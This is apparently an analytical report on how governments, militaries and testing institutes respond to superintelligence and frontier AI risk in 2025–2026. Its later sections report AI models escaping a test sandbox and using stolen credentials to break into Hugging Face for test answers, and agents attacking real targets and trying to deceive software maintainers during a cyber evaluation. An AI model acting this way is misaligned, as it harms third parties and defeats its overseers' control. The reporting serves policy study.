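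Mitre asked the government to do three things. The first was to understand the technology, which is hard because companies, not the state, are developing it. The second was to have the armed forces experiment with it and look for military uses, including possible routes to a wonder weapon. The third was to have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. These requests are modest, and none would slow the technology's development. The plan for a loss of control is perhaps the most valuable, because a government would want it whoever built the system.

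RAND now runs a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which uses research and war games to advise decision makers, and it commissioned a collection of papers with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines, among other questions, whether the greatest risks come in the ambiguous period before anyone has AGI. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* concluded that governments must prepare for several possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, stayed closer to the original worry and argued that whoever won the race would still face existential risks.

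### A prohibition, then a brake

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asked for far more than the institute had in 2023. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". The preamble listed "national security risks" among many concerns, from economic obsolescence to human extinction. Unlike the 2024 documents, the statement did not mention any rival country.

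More than 50,000 people had signed the open letter by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called them the broadest group ever to sign one on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute was proudest of the signatories' political range. They included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The letter was also signed by Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest military post in the United States.

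Rice and Mullen had spent their careers judging threats, so their support shows that the fear had spread beyond laboratories and philosophy departments. Both had left office, however, so they could lend the statement credibility but could not order anyone to act on it, and no government imposed the prohibition. The statement also left open the hard questions of who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how a country that stopped would know that others had stopped too.

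Events in 2026 affected governments more than the statement did. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

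Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that looked like a small version of Mitre's artificial entities. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

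A week after the disclosure, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which the systems' capabilities could exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to control the pace of AI development.

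In this letter, rivalry is an obstacle to slowing down because each company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. The employees therefore wanted a way for all of them to slow down together. The commission's reasoning in 2024 was nearly the opposite, with rivalry as the reason to go faster.

The request was also much smaller than a prohibition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* compares it to asking for brakes without asking anyone to press them, and notes that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the world must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, but only for "some point in the future", in a statement reproduced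 by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Washington's response was uneven. Nolan reports that officials had spent the previous two months holding back particular models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Yet ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September President Trump played down the need for checks on AI and did not want to cede an edge to China. When the heads of the leading laboratories backed a coordinated slowdown that month, Trump and his allies called their concerns overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Congress was divided and passed nothing.

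The pattern is less contradictory than it looks. Officials already knew how to restrict things like a model that breaks into computers, which an agency can test and a rival could steal or use. The letters asked them to prepare with China for a system that nobody had yet built.

### Back at the Security Council

The Council had returned to AI several times since 2023 without agreeing on much. The United States chaired a meeting in December 2024, where the invited experts included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about loss of control. South Korea convened an open debate in September 2025. The United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* lists its subjects as generative models, software that supports military decisions, and AI-enabled weapons. Speakers used the word "existential" about misuse and weaponization, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation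 Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. That December, four of the Council's 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and peace, which was welcomed in the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically on these risks. To justify bringing the subject to the Council, France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which RAND calls the problem of empowered nonexperts. Loss of control reached the Council alongside weapons proliferation, a concern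 it has dealt with for decades.

Amodei told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The proposals, summarised in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), were more limited than the warnings. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested methods for states to verify what a model can do, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

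Altman also spoke of keeping advanced AI under "meaningful human control", in Xinhua's words. Campaigners have long demanded this standard for autonomous weapons, and it is at least as hard to define for a general AI system as for a drone.

Britain and France supported rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not ignore the AI executives "because they are right", and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to create new global structures to constrain it. China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). The United States and China can each veto a Council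 resolution, so a binding one is unlikely while they disagree. At about the same time, the two countries were discussing a much narrower arrangement to notify each other of AI incidents.

The day before the meeting, Trump had praised AI as "superintelligence" while rejecting efforts to control it. A week later, the White House made "Super Intelligence" the official name for all AI. Sixty years earlier, Good had used almost the same word for a machine that might not stay docile.

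### The case for doubt

The charge that companies exaggerate the danger for profit is the weakest reply to these warnings as a whole, since Bengio and the retired officials are not selling AI models.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a better argument. It accepts that AI is improving quickly but denies that this leads to sudden power. Even when a system can do a task in a test, using it to change the world takes further steps. A new weapon needs factories, trials, trained crews and a doctrine, and a new drug needs patients who take it for months. AI does not set the pace of most of these steps, so its effects should spread over decades, as those of electricity did. During that time institutions could adapt and rivals could copy one another. If so, neither form of the concern about superintelligence is urgent, because no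 system would escape all at once and no state would gain a decisive lead. Mitre's point about adoption supports this view, as does the record of predictions, including Good's guess of 1978.

Participants at a meeting of experts reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed that timelines are uncertain and that the meaning of AGI is disputed. But they thought the risks grow as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research and planning, rather than depending on a single milestone. On this view, governments would be wrong to wait for proof of superintelligence before responding.

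The July break-in partly supports this. Although the models were well short of superintelligence, they left their test environment and attacked another company without being told to. A sceptic can answer that Hugging Face caught them with ordinary defences, which is how people cope with a normal technology. The sceptics' argument is much stronger for tanks, submarines and factories than for cyberattacks, because software can copy itself and act within hours, with nothing to build first.

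## How defence ministries and intelligence agencies use the idea of superintelligence

Security officials often write about AI, but their public documents mostly cover its misuse by terrorists and hostile states, and the possibility that rivals could pull ahead. They discuss AI that nobody controls much less often, and seldom in more than a few sentences.

### What the official documents cover

Agencies in rival countries warn of much the same misuses of AI. US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report to Congress, that China's armed forces probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2025 that terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, while states used it to manipulate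 elections and improve cyberattacks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its second version in September 2025, also lists the danger that terrorists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

The documents differ about rivals because some of the institutions that issued them are rivals of each other. The American assessment said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. NATO's AI strategy, revised in July 2024, aims to preserve the alliance's technological edge. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls for the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, above all in a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors to weapons by 2027. The first version of the Chinese framework, from 2024, listed the risk that foreign governments would cut off China's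 supply of chips and software.

The 2025 edition of the American document sorted threats by who was behind them, starting with criminals and terrorists, then covering China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in turn. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would not fit in any chapter unless an adversary had built it.

NATO discusses control as a property of its own equipment. One of its principles for responsible use, "governability", requires that people can detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and can switch it off. This is a good rule for a drone or a planning program, but it depends on the off switch working, which people who fear a loss of control doubt.

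China's official position is the most explicit of these. The 2024 framework described a possible future in which AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework comes from a technical standards committee as guidance for AI developers and users, so it does not limit what the Chinese armed forces may build. The Chinese government also has its own reasons to stress control, since it treats AI that spreads forbidden content as a security problem too. Still, the framework is an official text that Chinese diplomats could cite when discussing runaway AI, and an American equivalent would be hard to find.

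McCallum's speech is the clearest case of an intelligence chief taking up the idea. After listing misuses of AI, he turned to future risks from autonomous systems that might evade human oversight and control. He said that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film and was on the whole an optimist about technology, but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. This is the language of risk rather than threat, in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's terms, which is unusual for the head of a service that exists to catch spies and terrorists. McCallum said that MI5 and others were thinking about the problem, but he announced no new unit, budget or rule.

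The Pentagon has come closest to discussing superintelligence when arguing against delay. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, so Hegseth was admitting that this may fail and telling the department to accept that risk. That could be sensible for software that sorts supply requests. But his sentence makes no exception for a system so capable that people might not get a chance to correct the mistake, and accepting the risk there is much harder to defend.

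President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI directed agencies to harden government systems against AI-enabled risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order frames AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Both descriptions suggest that somebody is using the AI. The following month, however, OpenAI disclosed an attack with no adversary behind it, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face without instructions.

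### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

Congress has required the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, ordered the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed it in July 2025 as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final name omits AGI, but the committee's remit still includes it. The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare notes, so the members could disagree about whether it already exists.

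The remit is broad. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee has six duties:

- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI.
- Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to computing modelled on the brain.
- Assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
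- Analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's own networks would affect future commanders.
- Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals.
- Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and find ways to defend against it.

The committee's duties cover loss of control in the strategy for adoption, which must include guardrails that maintain "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical", and an assessment of whether people can override the AI. Congress did not ask what the Pentagon should do if a system resisted being overridden, or if one escaped from a private company. Two of the six duties are entirely about adversaries. The remit allows the committee to write the contingency plan for a loss of control that RAND's Jim Mitre recommended in 2025, but does not require it.

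The committee's members are senior enough to make decisions. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. The under secretary for policy is not a member, which is odd because the committee's first task is to write a policy, but the defence secretary can add others.

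The committee's members have very little time, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that they will hand the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle disputes between the services. The act gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to force action on software and autonomous systems, and Senator Jim Banks has shown interest in this one. In March 2026 he asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans within 60 days and suggested topics related to competition with China.

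Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee, three months after the deadline for doing so. It may still exist, because the act does not require the Pentagon to announce it. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee has no further deadline before the law ends it on 31 December 2027.

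Other parts of the same act give more definite instructions about AI that already exists. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. A separate Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models by June 2027 and apply it to all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in that plan. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used solely for research or testing don't count. The assessments could therefore miss the department's most capable model, which might well have only a few dozen users.

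Some members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to do more to study what AGI means for national security. An amendment to the next defence bill, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, would give the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for this purpose. By the end of the year, the office nearly had the word "superintelligence" in its name, though for a different reason.

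### The order of 29 September

The renaming of AI took about a week. President Trump proposed it in his speech to the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "Super Intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes and that the order mentions no other consultation.

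On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them. Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

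Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports the order's argument that the best current models go well beyond copying or automating particular human mental skills, and that as they improve, they represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The passages Giella quotes discuss promise and opportunity and mention no dangers.

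The order has little legal effect because existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording and scope, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. The order defines SI using the existing statutory definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Lawyers could dispute whether it also covers a system that pursues goals nobody gave it, which is what people worried about loss of control fear.

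The order gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to propose a better definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. That period ended on 28 November. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition and mentioned no replacement. The new one therefore does not seem to have been made public, although Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. Wiley expects it to build on Kratsios's September speech to the Security Council, which emphasised economic opportunity. If so, the definition is unlikely to reserve the term for systems that exceed human ability.

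Compliance has been patchy, even though Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Giella found that the State Department called a supply-chain initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance SI in science, but half of the 12 projects on one of its lists had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Wiley sees a practical problem, because federal documents could end up using different terms from state laws, technical standards and companies' own compliance rules.

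### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

Five days after the order, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". He also named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as members. According to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task Force* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to consult consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others.

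This only partly fits what securitization theory would predict. The country's top intelligence official now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the force lacks the exceptional powers that the theory treats as the purpose of securitizing an issue. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was concentrating on using current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Clayton may have got the job more for his abilities and standing in Washington than for the agencies he oversees; Gold quotes someone who calls him "hyper-competent".

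The new name has also made it harder to tell which group is doing what. Giella credits Clayton's group with recent guidance on corporate compliance, but the guidance appears to come from a Justice Department body called the Super Intelligence Task Force.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office supplies AI tools to the armed forces and supports the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders direct operations. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, said the mission was now to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" and "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

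The details in the announcement are more modest than the race to acquire AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024, although it sounds similar. The office received a logo, a web address and new social media accounts, while its programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before. It is meant to enable an "SI-First" military, which presumably means the same as an AI-first military. Nothing in the announcement concerns research on systems that exceed human ability, or on how to control them. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand and website redesign* (Vincent, 2026) observes that the change of terms does not mark a new technological milestone.

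The public did lose some information. The redesigned website names only Stanley and his principal deputy, while earlier versions also listed other officials. Pentagon spokespeople declined to tell Vincent who was running Maven. An anonymous source said that the officer appointed in August to run it had left and several other senior jobs were empty. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, accepted that reorganising is normal but said that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". If Maven contributes to a bad strike, Congress will want to know who was responsible for the software.

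The redesign resulted from the renaming, and it left outsiders knowing less just as the office took a much more ambitious title. It would be unfair to blame all of this on the order, because an office with many vacancies has fewer names to list and new leaders often redesign websites.

### What the new name does to the concern

The renaming can be read as a sign that the government has accepted the concern about superintelligence. Ten years ago few officials would have used the word in an official name. The order recognises that frontier systems are improving fast and may soon be different in kind, which has been the premise of warnings about superintelligence since Good's. That recognition will make it harder for the government to dismiss those warnings as science fiction. Trump conceded on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with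 that". An intelligence chief also now deals with AI every day, whatever the reason he was chosen.

Alternatively, the order may make the concern harder to state. The term "superintelligence" was useful because it distinguished a hypothetical system that people might not be able to control from the software they already use. If the government applies nearly the same word to both, a proposal to prohibit superintelligence can sound like a proposal to prohibit existing software such as spam filters. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, and a listener who knows only the official term could reasonably think he meant all AI. A Pentagon analyst who wants to warn about superintelligence now has to explain first that the memo is not about what the government calls "Super Intelligence".

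The second reading fits the evidence better. The order names a technology and praises it but names no threat, so it fails even the weakest test of a security response. Trump's remark about being careful was an aside made two months later, and no rule followed from it. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term "more aspirational than accurate", and security institutions do not normally guard against an aspiration. This does not mean that anyone set out to confuse the debate. Trump's own explanation, that "artificial" sounds fake, is about marketing and is enough to account for the new name.

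The damage may be limited. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, predicted that Congress would keep saying "artificial intelligence" and use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence. That would restore the distinction between the two terms. People can also describe the danger directly, as McCallum did when he spoke of systems that evade human control.

The law that requires the futures committee's report refers to artificial intelligence and AGI, while the order requires the Pentagon to write "Super Intelligence" in its reports. The committee will need some way to distinguish the AI that the department already uses from the far more capable systems that Congress asked it to prepare for.

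## How governments test frontier AI models for security risks

Government testers examine AI models that companies have already built, usually in the weeks before release, while defence planners write about AI that somebody may build one day. Britain and the United States both have specialised testing bodies, which depend on developers agreeing to share their models and cannot stop a release themselves.

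### How a test works

When governments test a frontier model before its release, the developer often gives them a version without some of its safety filters. The filters block dangerous requests, so testing with all of them on would not show what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

The testers then set the model tasks. For cyberattacks, they may put it on a simulated computer network, tell it to find a protected piece of data and see how far it gets. For biology and chemistry, they assess how much its help would add to what a person could do alone. They also switch the filters back on and try to defeat them, because the right remedy depends on both the model's abilities and the strength of its filters. The developer gets the results and can strengthen the filters, limit who uses the model, or release it as it is.

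Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science ministry but works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It tests models before and after release, and also examines how they behave when acting alone and how well they can influence people.

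By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). In its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, it found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards, including new "universal jailbreak" methods, which get round a model's filters for almost any request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have agreed with the British government to work with the institute. No law requires them to submit a model, so the time the institute has to test one depends largely on when the developer provides it.

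The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI safety institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains. Evaluators can also work in classified settings, where they can use secret knowledge about weapons and hacking methods, but outsiders cannot check their findings from this work.

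### What Mythos changed

Those agreements came a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their own software.

The restriction made sense because the ability to find flaws helps both defenders, who can fix them, and attackers, who can exploit them. A few weeks' head start for defenders could make a general release much less dangerous if they use the time to install the fixes.

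Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

A private company had just decided by itself who could use a tool with serious consequences for national security, and the US government had no settled procedure for such a decision. Officials drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, but President Trump thought it too regulatory and did not sign it. On 2 June he signed a very similar version that shortened the period to 30 days.

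### The order of 2 June

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about ordinary cyber defence. Under section 2, agencies had 30 days to start strengthening government networks. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities were to get easier access to AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

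Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The text does not mention CAISI, and the head of its parent agency is only one of the officials whom the system's designers must consult.

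The framework in clause (b) is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom it can help choose. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public release could come much later.

Clause (c) rules out using the section to require a licence or permit for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision could not rely on the order to challenge it.

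The threshold covers a narrow range of dangers. As worded, the order would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking. It also does not mention loss of control. Section 4 directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes there is a person to prosecute.

Developers have reasons to take part even though the order sets no penalty for refusing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. They consider the American approach comparatively light and think the British institute gives government a more established role, although its tests are also voluntary.

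### A framework kept private

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official said they had finished it on time, but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

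The next day the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but smaller laboratories were unhappy that they could not see the rules.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as a closed one, whose developer does not release the weights, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Several officials would take part in the review, so no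 single office would be in charge.

The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and this is a large gap if the aim is to control dangerous cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Reviewing closed models can still give defenders some time, but within about half a year attackers may be able to download a similar model, which nobody could then recall. Both open models are Chinese, so an American rule could not have stopped their developers from publishing them.

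It is harder to find out who has used the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner added that outsiders could not tell whether a developer in the programme may also share its model with a foreign government. This matters a great deal to the British institute, whose work depends on American companies.

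Keeping the benchmark secret is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from published tests what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. These reasons hardly apply to a document about who may see a model and for how long.

### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. The suspension covered all customers, presumably because Anthropic could not reliably tell which were foreign.

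Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this as a response to pressure. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release.

Conner, who works for a centre-left think tank, had already argued against these measures in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In Conner's view, the framework is voluntary "in name only", because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, without published standards, court review or a law from Congress. When Trump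 signed the order, the administration denied in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* that it was in the business of "picking winners and losers".

The evidence for a hidden licensing system is circumstantial. Both episodes happened before the framework existed, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. But Stratfor, a commercial risk-analysis firm, saw a similar shift and objected to it for a different reason, that restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones. A developer also seems unlikely to refuse a request from officials who have just taken a competitor's product off the market.

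The American government can act on a bad test result through steps outside the testing procedure. The NSA can designate a model as covered, and the Commerce Department can then use export law to restrict it. Neither step requires the government to tell the public what the tests found.

### When tests reached the outside world

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July was the first of several. Anthropic also reported incidents, and by early September CBS News was calling one of Anthropic's disclosures the fourth of its kind.

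Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident, which it made public on 4 August, the day the White House was reviewing its framework with the companies. The institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which seven models attempted a challenge 122 times in all. In 10 of those attempts, an AI agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. They rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

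No model broke out of its test environment this time. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and not told the agents what was off limits. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task by permitted means, but the institute found the same behaviour when the instructions were correct. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) identified the unprompted attempt to deceive real people as the new element.

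Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new products were. That might be a fair question to ask of a company, but it does not fit the British institute, which sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

The institute could not say at first whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and it returned to the question in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and examined the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models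 from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. A model's belief that its targets are simulated therefore does little to excuse the attacks, and is even less reliable as a protection for real people.

The AI Security Institute stopped the test within an hour of discovering the problem, paused its riskiest cyber tests, and asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing at the start of October, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Australian government published guidance for other testers, *Securing AI testing environments*. Members of the US Congress introduced bills including an AI Kill Switch Act, but none passed.

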